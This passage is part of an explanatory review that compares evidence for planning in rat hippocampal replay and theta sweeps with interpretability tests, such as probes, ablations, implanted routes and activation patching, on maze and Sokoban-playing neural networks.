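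### Sweeps that point straight at the goal

The 2026 study of theta sweeps by Yu and colleagues used the Honeycomb maze, which has 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters can raise and lower. The rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them. It can rarely head straight for the goal, and it often turns on the spot while it waits. The directions of the goal, the rat's movement and its head therefore differ much more often than on an ordinary track.

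To see which of these the sweeps followed, the researchers calculated how tightly the sweeps clustered when measured relative to each one:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\theta_i\right)^2+\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sin\theta_i\right)^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between sweep $i$ and the reference direction, and $N$ is the number of sweeps. $R$ is 1 if every sweep makes the same angle with the reference and close to 0 if the angles are spread evenly. The sweeps clustered most tightly around the goal direction, less tightly around the movement direction, and only weakly around the head direction.

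The researchers then moved the goal. They recorded 13 trials with the original goal, trained the rats on a new one, and recorded 13 more. Four rats learned the new goal, though one needed six days of training, and their sweeps then pointed towards it more than towards the old one. But all four had changed their behaviour before the second recording, so we can't tell from these data whether the sweeps changed first. A fifth rat kept returning to the old goal after extended training, and the researchers left it out of this analysis. Its data could have helped test whether sweeps guide movement, because sweeps that pointed to the new goal while the rat walked to the old one could not have been guiding its walk.

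Sweeps during the last five seconds of waiting clustered more tightly around the goal direction before correct choices (24,200 sweeps) than before mistakes (7,938), even after controlling for the rat's distance from the goal. But the direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat moved next, as expected, since the rat did not yet know which platforms would rise.

Yu and colleagues also decoded 537 replay events from moments when the rat was paused at least 50 centimetres from the goal. These pointed towards the goal too, although the rat had never been able to run there directly. This is good evidence that replay doesn't simply repeat past paths. But neither the sweeps nor the replays look much like a route the rat could follow, because they cross platforms that are unavailable to walk on. They would help a rat choose the platform nearer to the goal, but they don't specify a sequence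 of steps.

The three experiments show that replay does not always follow the current goal. It followed the goal in the barrier arena and on the Honeycomb maze, where the rat had to remember one rewarded place, but did the opposite in the T-maze, where both arms always held a reward. This difference between the tasks might explain the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

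### Why a change of route is not enough

Even if the decoded route switches to the new goal every time, the agent could have a cached policy that takes the goal as an input. In the ring maze, such a policy could be a table with 240 entries, one for each combination of agent square and target square, such as "in the bottom left with the target in the bottom right, go right." When the target moves, the agent looks up a different entry and changes direction at once, and a powerful enough probe can still compute the new route from the two squares.

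The model that Yu and colleagues built to explain the sweeps they observed raises the same difficulty for brains. They fed a signal for the direction of the goal into a simulated network of direction cells, which then drove the place cells. The simulated sweeps pointed at the goal with this signal and alternated to the left and right of the direction of movement without it. The sweeps could therefore follow the goal without the network having to evaluate any paths.

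Goals the agent never trained on, or at least new combinations of goal and terrain, are therefore as important here as new combinations of start and goal were in the prediction test. The barrier experiment meets this criterion well.

The experimenter should also change only the goal. If the walls move at the same time, as they did in the barrier experiment, a new route might be a response to either change. The agent should have no chance to practise the new route before the test. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues met this condition in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*. People first learned a two-stage task, then revisited only the second stage, where the best state had changed in some blocks, and finally chose from the start again. They had not practised the opening choice with the new rewards, so practice could not explain a change in that choice.

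As the title suggests, though, people may use replay between the phases to update their habits. That would be background planning, which the definition of a plan excludes. This is easier to rule out in networks, because researchers can freeze the weights so that nothing the network does between the change and the test can alter its policy.

A route that guides behaviour should change before the behaviour does. If it changes afterwards, it may simply reflect a choice the agent has already made. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki found that theta sequences and the synchronous firing that accompanies ripples both increased as rats updated their strategy in response to a new salient location, which gives some reason to look closely at the moment of change.

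Finally, the new route has to avoid the walls. A straight line to the goal shows only that the agent represents where the goal is. A path around an obstacle is harder to explain by the goal's position alone, particularly if the obstacle has just appeared.

### The goal shift test in the ring maze

Researchers can apply all these controls to the ring maze. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, as before. They freeze its weights and train a probe to decode its route, leaving out every episode with the targets and walls they will use in the test. They make one change to the maze before the agent's first move, then compare the decoded route and first action with those from the unchanged maze.

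The table shows what three agents would do. The first has a fixed habit of going up the left side. The second uses its own square and the target's to find a direction in a lookup table it learned on the open ring. The third plans by tracing both routes around the ring and taking the shortest open one.

| Change | Fixed habit | Policy that reads the goal | Planner | Planner's decoded route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
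| Target moves to the bottom right corner | Goes up | Goes right | Goes right | Right 4 times |
| Target moves to the bottom right corner, wall blocks the middle of the bottom corridor | Goes up | Goes right and hits the wall | Goes up | Up 4, right 4, down 4 |
| Target moves one square further along the top | Goes up | Goes up | Goes up | Up 4, right 2 |

The first row distinguishes only the fixed habit from the other two agents, while the second distinguishes a planner from a policy that reads the goal. Because the second row also changes the terrain, researchers should compare it with the first, which has the target in the same place and differs only in the wall. The fixed habit happens to start in the correct direction in the second row, which is a reason not to rely on a single change.

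In the last row, all three agents make the same first five moves, and their routes differ only at the end. If a probe decodes the extra step before the agent has left its corner, its output can't depend on the next move alone. The probe might still be using the target's position to predict the extra step, so the observation baseline needs to be tested on the same unfamiliar targets. If the baseline fails on them and the probe on the activations succeeds, the network probably represents routes in a form common to many goals.

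Researchers can test the timing by moving the target during a trip. Say the agent has gone two squares up towards the original target when the target moves to the bottom right corner. Turning back takes six steps and going on takes ten. The researchers decode the route at each layer of the network, or after each round of computation if the network has several per move. A planner's decoded route should become "down, down, right, right, right, right" before its preferred action switches from up to down. If the action switches first, the route can't have caused the switch.

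The evidence would favor a plan if, on the agent's first attempt at an unfamiliar combination of goal and terrain, a complete and passable new route appeared before the action changed and the baseline couldn't recover that route. If the agent succeeds only on familiar combinations, a cached policy is the better explanation.

Even an agent that passes this test may not be tracing a path. If it trained on many wall layouts, it could have learned the rule "take the shorter way unless there is a wall in it," which handles every new combination in the ring. The test is more convincing in environments where no such short rule is known, such as Sokoban, whose walls change from one level to the next.

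### Changing the goal inside the network

When researchers move the target in the input, the route and the behaviour can both change for separate reasons, as in the agent with an unused prediction. In a stronger test, researchers leave the input unchanged and edit the network's representation of the goal. If the route and the behaviour both follow the edited goal while the input still shows the old one, both depend on that representation.

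Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at such an edit in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network had 15 convolutional layers and steered an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. Even the ordinary goal shift test, in which the cheese was placed elsewhere, gave a mixed result, as the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. In 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

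About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in all 11 with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

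The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each action on the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

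where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct action at step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound better than they are. An agent with a 0.695 chance of the correct action at each step has less than a 3% chance of going straight to a square ten steps away. Squares far from the path to the top right were especially hard to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

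This is good evidence that the network represents a goal and uses it. But Mini and colleagues decoded the goal's location, not a route to it. A policy that looks up its next action from the goal's location would respond to the edit in the same way, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a plan from a cached policy.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* later examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to a direction in which the agent should go. Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the familiar corner area, but often to the top right when it is elsewhere. This helps locate the failure, but a signal for the next direction isn't a route either. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism of planning itself in a recurrent network that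 plays Sokoban.

A full internal goal shift test would combine the two kinds of work. In the ring maze, researchers would keep the target at the top of the input, edit the goal representation to mark the bottom right corner, and decode the route from a later layer. If the network plans, the route should run along the bottom corridor and the agent should go right. If the route changes but the agent still goes up, the network computes the route from the goal but doesn't use it to choose the action.

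## Is the route needed for success, and does anything downstream read it?

A decoded route can match an agent's behaviour and change with its goal even if the agent doesn't use the route to choose its actions. To rule that out, researchers have to interfere with the route, either to see whether the agent succeeds without it or to find which downstream computations use it.

These two tests can give different results. An agent might use its route to choose actions and still succeed without it, because it has a backup that works nearly as well. Another agent might fail without its route only because the same activity also represents its current position.

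### Interrupting ripples on a W-shaped track

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, cut ripples short in rats that were learning a W-shaped maze. The rats earned rewards by visiting the ends of its three arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. An inbound trip, from an outer arm back to the centre, follows the same rule every time. On an outbound trip, from the centre to an outer arm, the rat has to remember which outer arm it visited last and go to the other one.

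When the apparatus detected a ripple, it sent an electrical pulse into the fibres that connect the two hippocampi. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its onset and suppressed firing for about 100 milliseconds. Six rats received this treatment. Four others received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, which left the activity during the ripple intact, and another four had no implants. All the rats ran two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days.

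Each of the six rats with interrupted ripples learned the outbound rule more slowly than all eight controls and did worse than all of them on the last two days. If the treatment made no difference, only 2 of the 3,003 equally likely ways to divide 14 rats into groups of six and eight would separate the groups this completely on either measure. On inbound trips, the six rats did as well as the controls.

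This result is strong because the rats' inbound trips were normal. If the pulses had distressed the rats or damaged their sense of place, they should have done worse on both kinds of trip. Place fields were also about as stable as in the controls (the average correlation between a day's two sessions was 0.80, compared with 0.81 in the controls), and the usual reactivation during rest was intact.

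It is less clear which ability the rats lost. As Jadhav and colleagues note, an outbound choice requires a rat to remember the last outer arm and use that memory to plan a trip to the other one. A rat that could plan but had forgotten the last arm would make the same mistakes as one that remembered it but couldn't plan. The rats were also still learning the rule during these eight days. Three control rats got worse when the experimenters began to interrupt their ripples on days 9 and 10, which suggests that ripples also help rats apply a rule they already know, although the sample is small.

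### Making ripples longer

In 2019, Fernández-Ruiz et al. tried the reverse. They made hippocampal neurons sensitive to light. Whenever they detected a ripple, they shone a light for 100 milliseconds, roughly doubling the ripple's length. In control sessions, the light came 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after the ripple and produced a separate, artificial one. The rats followed the same alternation rule on an M-shaped maze, with a 20-second wait before each outbound choice.

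Rats made better outbound choices when the experimenters lengthened their ripples than when the light came late or not at all, and they reached 80% correct in fewer sessions. Inbound trips didn't change. When the experimenters instead cut ripples short with 10-millisecond pulses in five of the rats, outbound choices got worse.

The late light served as a control because it also added ripple-like activity but did not help. The artificial ripples it produced carried little information about place. When light instead prolonged a natural ripple, it mostly recruited cells that had not fired in the natural part. These cells more often had place fields on the side arms, and they tended to represent the same side arm as the cells that had just fired. So prolonging the ripple seems to have extended a path that the hippocampus had already begun to represent.

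But both studies treated every detected ripple alike, whether it depicted the arm the rat was about to enter, the one it had just left or somewhere else. They therefore show that something about waking ripples helps rats make outbound choices, but not that a rat needs to replay the left arm to go left.

### Rats that succeed anyway

Some later interventions have had little or no effect. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and colleagues (2024) used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples in three tasks, with five rats in each. In one task, rats visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to find the other four from memory. They did this without error on 68% of trials with interrupted ripples, 73% with late pulses and 72% with no pulses. The other two tasks required rats to learn which four arms held food that day, or in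 what order to visit four arms. Interrupting ripples had no clear effect on performance in either.

These rats already knew the rules and only had to remember new places, whereas the rats on the W-shaped track were learning a rule over several days. Deceuninck and colleagues therefore suggest that waking ripples affect memory over hours or longer and do not guide the next choice. This explains most of the conflict, but not why the three control rats got worse after eight days of practice.

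The null result has some weaknesses. The 99% confidence interval around the 68% runs from 57% to 77%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate deficit. The system also took a median of 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple, and by then a typical ripple, which lasts under 100 milliseconds, was more than half over. Pulses triggered by ripples also miss replays that occur without a ripple, and Widloski and Foster found such replays to be fairly common.

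Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023) avoided these problems in *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* by silencing the hippocampus itself. They closely copied Pfeiffer and Foster's arena task, in which decoded routes had matched the rats' upcoming trips home. Forty minutes before a session, they infused the hippocampus of 28 rats with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. From the fifth trial on, the rats' paths home were about as short as after an infusion without the drug. They were longer only on trials 2 to 4, when the home location was still new.

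The same dose ruined the performance of 15 of these rats in a water maze, where they had to remember the location of a hidden platform that moved every day, so the drug evidently worked. Some replay may have survived, because the experimenters checked the silencing in other, anaesthetized rats and did not record from the ventral hippocampus. Even so, this is the best evidence that rats can make these trips without replay. Duszkiewicz and colleagues raise the possibility that another part of the brain computes the path and the hippocampus only receives the result.

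The hippocampus may still contribute when it is working, because a rat with a silenced hippocampus might switch to another method, such as keeping track of its own movements. A test of need can show that an agent has an alternative, but not which method it normally uses.

### Disrupting one memory but not another

To show that the content of replay matters, experimenters have to decode it quickly enough to interrupt only the events that depict a chosen place. Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020) did this with whole environments in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*. After animals learned the locations of goals in two environments, the researchers disrupted reactivation of only one environment, and the animals later had trouble recalling the goals there.

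In a thesis on this work, Gridchyn (2018) reports that the place-cell map also changed more in the targeted environment, but that the original map came back when the animal relearned the task. Jozsef Csicsvari, who led the research, concludes in the Institute of Science and Technology Austria's *Librarian of memory* that the memory was still there and that replay is needed to find it again.

This is good evidence that content matters, because a general side effect of the stimulation should have affected both environments. However, the experiment targeted replays of an environment rather than a route, and disrupted them after learning rather than just before a choice, so it supports a role for replay in memory. To test planning, experimenters would have to wait until a rat is about to choose an arm, block only replays of the left arm, and see whether the rat becomes worse at going left when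 it should. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published that experiment.

*Real-time classification of experience-related ensemble spiking patterns for closed-loop applications* describes a system that detects replay of a stretch of maze chosen by the experimenter and responds while the rat is still on the maze. *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* reports that training increased ripples in a chosen period before reward but did not change the content of replay. Coulter and colleagues (2025) trained rats to generate hippocampal representations of particular places away from their current location. This is a step towards implanting a route, although a single distant place is not a route.

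### Does another brain area read the route?

The prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports working memory and switching between rules, is the usual candidate for a downstream reader of replay. Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Dynamics of Awake Hippocampal-Prefrontal Replay for Spatial Learning and Memory-Guided Decision Making*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus simultaneously while rats learned the alternation task. Hippocampal replay depicted a range of available paths, including some the rat did not take. Coordinated activity in the two areas distinguished the correct path from the alternatives. This fits the suggestion that replay presents options and another area selects one.

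*Prefrontal Cortical Neurons Are Selective for Non-Local Hippocampal Representations during Replay and Behavior* (Berners-Lee, Wu and Foster, 2021) reports that some individual prefrontal neurons changed their firing according to which place the hippocampus was representing, even though the rat was somewhere else. A downstream reader would need at least this much selectivity, because a cell that responded equally to every replay could not signal which path was being replayed.

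Correlated activity in two areas does not show that one reads the other. A third area could drive both, or the prefrontal cortex could select a destination and trigger hippocampal replay of the path there. Even if the hippocampus does drive the prefrontal cells, the rat may use the signal to store a memory and choose its next arm by other means.

*Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay* (Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry, 2017) gives some support to the last possibility. Just before a rat set off or just after it arrived, replay favored the current path, and this task-focused replay predicted how accurately the rat chose next. During longer pauses, the bias towards the current path disappeared. The researchers also recorded grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, in the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which receive output from the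 hippocampus. These cells replayed coherently with the hippocampus during the longer pauses, when replay was least related to the next trip, but not around movement. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* gives further reason for caution about such findings.

The prefrontal cortex also produces its own sequences. *Replay of Behavioral Sequences in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Rule Switching* (2020) found prefrontal replay of positions relative to the start and the goal in rats that had to switch between two rules. In a talk on the research, *The medial prefrontal cortex replays generalized sequences*, Käfer adds that this replay was more common when rats switched rules well, while hippocampal replay was less common. In *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning* (2025), den Bakker and Kloosterman report that prefrontal neurons signal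 a rat's upcoming choice independently of hippocampal ripples, though not all of the evidence convinced the journal's reviewers. An observer could easily mistake such activity for a readout of hippocampal replay if both favored the same arm.

A better test is to leave the hippocampus alone and disrupt the suspected reader just when the signal should arrive. *Sharp-wave-ripple-associated activity in the medial prefrontal cortex supports spatial rule switching* (den Bakker, Van Dijck and colleagues, 2023) compared silencing the prefrontal cortex straight after each ripple with silencing it after a random delay. Rats learned new alternation sequences less well when the silencing came straight after the ripple. This shows that prefrontal activity at that moment matters for learning the sequences, but the silencing stops everything the area does in that window, not only its response to replay.

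The answer may also depend on the task. Duszkiewicz and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in 25 rats, and the rats' trips home in the arena got no worse. *Hippocampo-cortical circuits for selective memory encoding, routing, and replay* reports that different cortical areas read out different groups of hippocampal cells, so experimenters who monitor or silence only one area could miss readout in another.

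### Removing the route from a network

In a network, researchers can try to delete the route and little else. Suppose a feature of the route, such as which way round the ring it goes, corresponds to one direction in the activations, given by a vector $u$ of length 1. They can replace the component of the activations along $u$ with its average:

$$g'=g-\left(u^{\top}(g-\bar g)\right)u$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the activations $g$ over many runs. The part of $g$ perpendicular to $u$ doesn't change. Setting the component along $u$ to zero would be simpler, but if it normally varies between 5 and 7, the rest of the network may fail just because it has never received a zero. An average can cause the same problem if the component is normally either high or low and never in between. Using the component's value from another, randomly chosen run is safer.

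Researchers should then train a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe can still decode the route, the ablation was incomplete. Ripple-triggered pulses in hippocampal studies have a similar limitation, since they leave some replay intact.

The next step is to compare tasks that need several steps, which correspond to the outbound trips, with tasks that need one, which correspond to the inbound trips. If the agent relies on a route, ablating the route should make it do worse on the longer tasks but leave it able to do the one-step tasks. However, almost any damage can produce this pattern. An agent that takes the correct action 99% of the time completes 99% of one-step tasks and about 90% of ten-step tasks. If an ablation damages something unrelated to planning and the agent now takes the correct action 95% of the time, it still completes 95% of one-step tasks but only about 60%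 of ten-step tasks.

Scoring only the first action avoids this problem. In the ring maze, researchers would compare trips where the target is next to the agent with trips where it is several squares away. Distant targets may still be harder for reasons unrelated to the route, so researchers should also ablate other directions along which the activations vary just as much. If these ablations cause the same extra damage on distant targets, the damage isn't specific to the route. Researchers have ablated path channels, which are activations in a Sokoban network that mark the direction of later moves. They have also ablated an attention head in a chess network, a component that moves information between squares.

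### Implanting a different route

If an agent has a backup, it may still succeed after its route is deleted. Researchers can instead implant a different route by steering the agent's activations. If the agent then takes the long corridor of the ring maze even though the shorter way is open, something downstream must be reading the activations they changed.

A large enough change in any direction might disrupt a network, so the usual control is to add random vectors of equal size. This control is weaker than it looks, because a random vector mostly misses the directions that affect the network's behavior. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.18 for the 32 activations that Bush and colleagues' probe read at each square. A stricter control uses vectors that also represent something in the network,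 such as the same route vector placed at a square far from the agent's path, or a vector for another property that a probe can decode. In every case, the altered activations should stay within the range that the network normally produces.

The agent should also follow the implanted route beyond its first step, because a vector that only makes "right" more likely would also send the agent into the long corridor. In a maze with more junctions, researchers could implant a route that matches the agent's own until the second junction. If the agent takes the implanted turn there, the edit has affected more than the next action.

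This is possible only if the edit lasts. A recurrent network may carry the edited route forward or replace it with a newly computed one. A feedforward network starts again at every move, so researchers have to repeat the edit each time. They should then check whether edits at distant squares affect the next action, since edits at the agent's own square might alter that action directly.

### Cutting only the connection to the action

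Deleting or implanting a route doesn't show which component reads it. In a network, researchers can find out by changing what one component receives. They give the action output a route from a different run, while every other component receives the real one. A probe still decodes the real route, and the reward estimate still responds to it. If the agent follows the route from the other run, the action output reads the route through that connection. Researchers can also cut the connection by giving only the action output an average in place of the route.

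The table shows what four agents would do in the ring maze with the target at the top. The last agent uses its position but not its route. The same activations encode both, so deleting or disconnecting them removes the position along with the route.

| Agent | Delete the route | Implant the long corridor | Cut the connection to the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses by the route, no backup | Fails | Goes right | Fails |
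| Chooses by the route, has a backup | Succeeds | Goes right | Succeeds |
| Uses the route only to estimate reward | Succeeds | Goes up | Succeeds |
| Chooses by its position, stored with the route | Fails | Goes up | Fails |

Deleting the route does not distinguish the agent with a backup from the agent that uses its route only to estimate reward, and it wrongly suggests that the agent choosing by its position needs the route. Cutting the connection has the same faults here. Implanting a route correctly shows whether each agent uses the route to choose, but not whether the agent needs it to succeed. Researchers therefore need to implant a route to test whether the agent uses it, delete the route to test whether the agent needs it, and intervene on single connections to find which part of the agent reads it.

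### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Implanting activations can also give misleading results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied a form of activation patching that replaces only the component of the activations along a chosen direction. They found that a patch can change a network's behaviour in the expected way by switching on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

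A version of their small mathematical example fits the ring maze. Let $x$ be 1 when the agent should go right and −1 when it should go up. The network has three activations, and it goes right if its output $y$ is positive and up if it is negative:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

A probe can decode the agent's direction from the activation $h_1$, but the output doesn't depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always zero in normal use, so the choice depends only on $h_3$.

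Now take a run in which the agent should go up, so $h=(-1,0,-1)$. Researchers patch it with the component along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run in which the agent should go right, so $h^{*}=(1,0,1)$:

$$h'=h+v\,v^{\top}(h^{*}-h)=(-1,0,-1)+(1,1,0)=(0,1,-1)$$

The output becomes $2\times1-1=1$, and the agent goes right, even though $h_3$, which normally determines the choice, keeps its old value. The direction $v$ combines $h_1$, which varies but doesn't affect the output, with $h_2$, which can affect the output but never varies without the patch. The patch carries the difference in $h_1$ over into $h_2$, so the result wrongly suggests that the researchers have found the representation that controls the choice.

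Patching each activation separately exposes the problem. Replacing $h_1$ has no effect because the output ignores it, and replacing $h_2$ has no effect because it is zero in both runs. The network also never produces $h_2=1$ by itself, which is another reason to check the range of the altered activations.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect when a language model had to identify who in a sentence was receiving something, and when it had to recall facts. They also describe a case in which patching a direction does identify the right representation, so their result doesn't rule out the method. The danger is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search can favor these combinations. A direction from a probe may be less likely to involve a dormant pathway, but researchers still need to check it.

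### Reading a route as a route

Even a component that responds to the decoded route may not use it as a route. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

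A decoded route meets the criterion of use only if the network uses more than the next step. The action output might depend only on the decoded arrow at the agent's own square, in which case the other arrows could be correct without affecting anything. Researchers can test this by leaving the first arrow alone and editing a distant one. In the ring maze, they would add the vector for "never" at the top left corner, so that the decoded route up the left side no longer reaches the target. The agent should then become more likely to go right if the network uses the whole route, but will still go up if it uses only the next step.

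The same edit tests for misrepresentation, because the corridor is still open. If the agent turns away from the corridor, it has acted on a false route. An agent that never makes this mistake may be checking its route against the input or ignoring the route.

The agent's own mistakes offer a more natural test. Researchers could collect trips on which the agent takes the longer way and its decoded route shows this too, then implant the shorter route before the first move. If this corrects the mistakes more often than control vectors of equal size do, the wrong routes were probably causing them.

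## Does the route decoded from Sokoban networks pass the tests?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled warehouse until each one sits on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The levels in the two main studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

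Unlike the ring maze, Sokoban has no known shortcut rule. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to solve every level. A network that reliably solves new levels could still rely on many learned habits, but one simple habit would not be enough.

### A network that computes several times per move

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in 2019. Each layer's activations form 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number per square of the board. The version in both studies has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, so nine layers of computation separate a new observation from the next move. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The activations carry over from one move to the next.

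Each layer updates its memory as follows:

$$c^{n}=f^{n}\odot c^{n-1}+i^{n}\odot j^{n},\qquad h^{n}=o^{n}\odot\tanh(c^{n})$$

Here $n$ counts ticks, $c$ is the layer's internal memory (the cell state), $h$ is what it passes on (the hidden state), and $\odot$ multiplies two maps entry by entry. At each tick the layer computes four new maps, called gates. The gate $f$ controls how much old memory the layer keeps, $i$ and $j$ together determine what it adds, and $o$ controls how much it passes on. The layer computes each gate by taking weighted sums over the three-by-three block around each square, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A set of these weights is called a kernel. Information therefore spreads mostly one square at a time, although each layer also receives a pooled summary of the whole board.

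The DRC learns from rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and has no explicit model of what its moves will do. But it behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque and colleagues cite Guez's finding that the solve rate rose by 4.7% when the network received the first observation ten times, which gave it extra time to compute. In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and others found that a DRC often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its decoded plan changes faster during these pauses.

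Bush and colleagues trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a different DRC, trained for two billion steps as part of the 2024 work. The two networks received the board in different formats but were trained on the same collection of 900,000 levels, and the two teams share one researcher. Agreement between the studies is therefore stronger evidence than a single result, but the experiments are closely related.

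### Predicting moves from the activations

Besides the probe described earlier, which predicts how the agent will next step onto a square, Bush and colleagues trained one for the direction in which the next box to leave the square will go. For most squares, the correct answer from both probes is "never". A probe that always said "never" would thus have high accuracy, so the researchers scored each answer by its F1:

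$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the fraction of the probe's uses of an answer that are right, and the recall $R$ is the fraction of true cases it finds. The table gives the range of scores over the four directions in new levels, using activations from the second layer.

| What the probe receives | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
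| Raw input at the square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Activations in the 3-by-3 block | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Raw input in the 3-by-3 block | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

Outperforming the one-square baseline shows little, because that baseline receives only the contents of the square, while the activations there already contain information from across the board. The nine-square baseline is fairer, and the probe on activations still outperforms it by a wide margin. Bush and colleagues also tried blocks of up to seven by seven squares. The extra squares improved the baseline much more than they improved the probe on activations, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square in the activations at that square.

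The rat experiments were hard to interpret because a decoded route could be a replay of an earlier trip. An agent starting a new Sokoban level has no earlier trip to remember, so its decoded route can't be a replay of one. The probes often decode a complete solution within the first few moves.

Because the agent solves nearly every level, the overall scores can't show whether the decoded route follows what the agent will do or just the correct solution. A set of hand-made levels helps separate the two. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target on the entrance square with a box beside it. The obvious first push, moving the nearby box onto the entrance target, seals the corridor. Without extra time, the agent makes this mistake in the levels with the longest corridors. In the five examples that Bush and colleagues display, the decoded route begins with the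 same mistake. During extra thinking time, the route grows back from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the decoded first push changes to one that leaves the corridor open. Though there are only five examples, they suggest that the decoded route shows what the agent will do even when it is wrong.

The agent needed more thinking time to solve at least half the levels as the corridors got longer, from no steps for the shortest to three for the longest. One would expect this if a search has to cover the length of the corridor.

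Bush and colleagues also measured how the route develops on ordinary levels. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and averaged the probes' scores over 1,000 episodes. The scores rose with the number of ticks. Part of this rise may come from the probes, which were trained on activations from all stages of an episode and may fit the first few ticks poorly. The evidence from the corridor levels doesn't have this weakness, because the agent's behaviour improved there too.

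### Reading the route without a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues read the route directly from individual channels. They inspected all 96 and identified 59 as *path channels*. In 20 of these, strong activity at a square marks the direction in which a box will leave it. Another 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37 channels, 8 mainly mark targets, 8 represent the next move, and the researchers could not interpret the other 21.

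Reading a single channel is a useful check on the probes because it leaves less room for the decoder to compute the answer itself. The researchers still used the agent's behaviour to label the channels, and they had to correct for some channels being shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

They also reported how well the channels predict moves at different distances into the future, which the prediction test requires. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. The channels for the next move predict that move almost perfectly, but little beyond it. Some other channels predict well up to about 10 steps ahead, and others from about 10 steps ahead until the end of the episode.

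A high AUC can coexist with many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose boxes will leave 2% of squares in a given direction, and a threshold catches 95% of those squares and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Then only about 28% of the flags are correct. The individual channels are noisy. When the researchers fitted the box channels' activity with a linear combination of board features and future moves, the fit had a 66.4% correlation with the real activity, leaving more than half the variation unexplained. They consider this correlation a lower bound, partly because the channels also represent routes the network considers and then rejects.

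Both studies decode arrows on a map that show where each box will go but not which box goes first, so they don't recover a full sequence of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from the whole board's activations, but the probes did only a little better than the baseline. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another. The decoded route therefore predicts the paths well, but the order in which the agent follows them remains mostly unexplained.

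### How the network builds a route

Because single channels represent the route, Taufeeque and colleagues could study the kernels that connect them and work out how the route forms.

The process starts beside the boxes and targets, where kernels that read the board activate path channels. This creates short pieces of route that lead away from a box or into a target. Similar kernels start the agent's own path.

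Other kernels then extend these pieces. In a channel for "right", one kernel passes activity to the next square on the right, which continues a route forward from a box. Another passes it to the left, which continues a route backward from a target. Leaving out the gates and several smaller terms, the amount added at square $x$ along a row is roughly

$$\Delta a(x)=w_f\,a(x-1)+w_b\,a(x+1)$$

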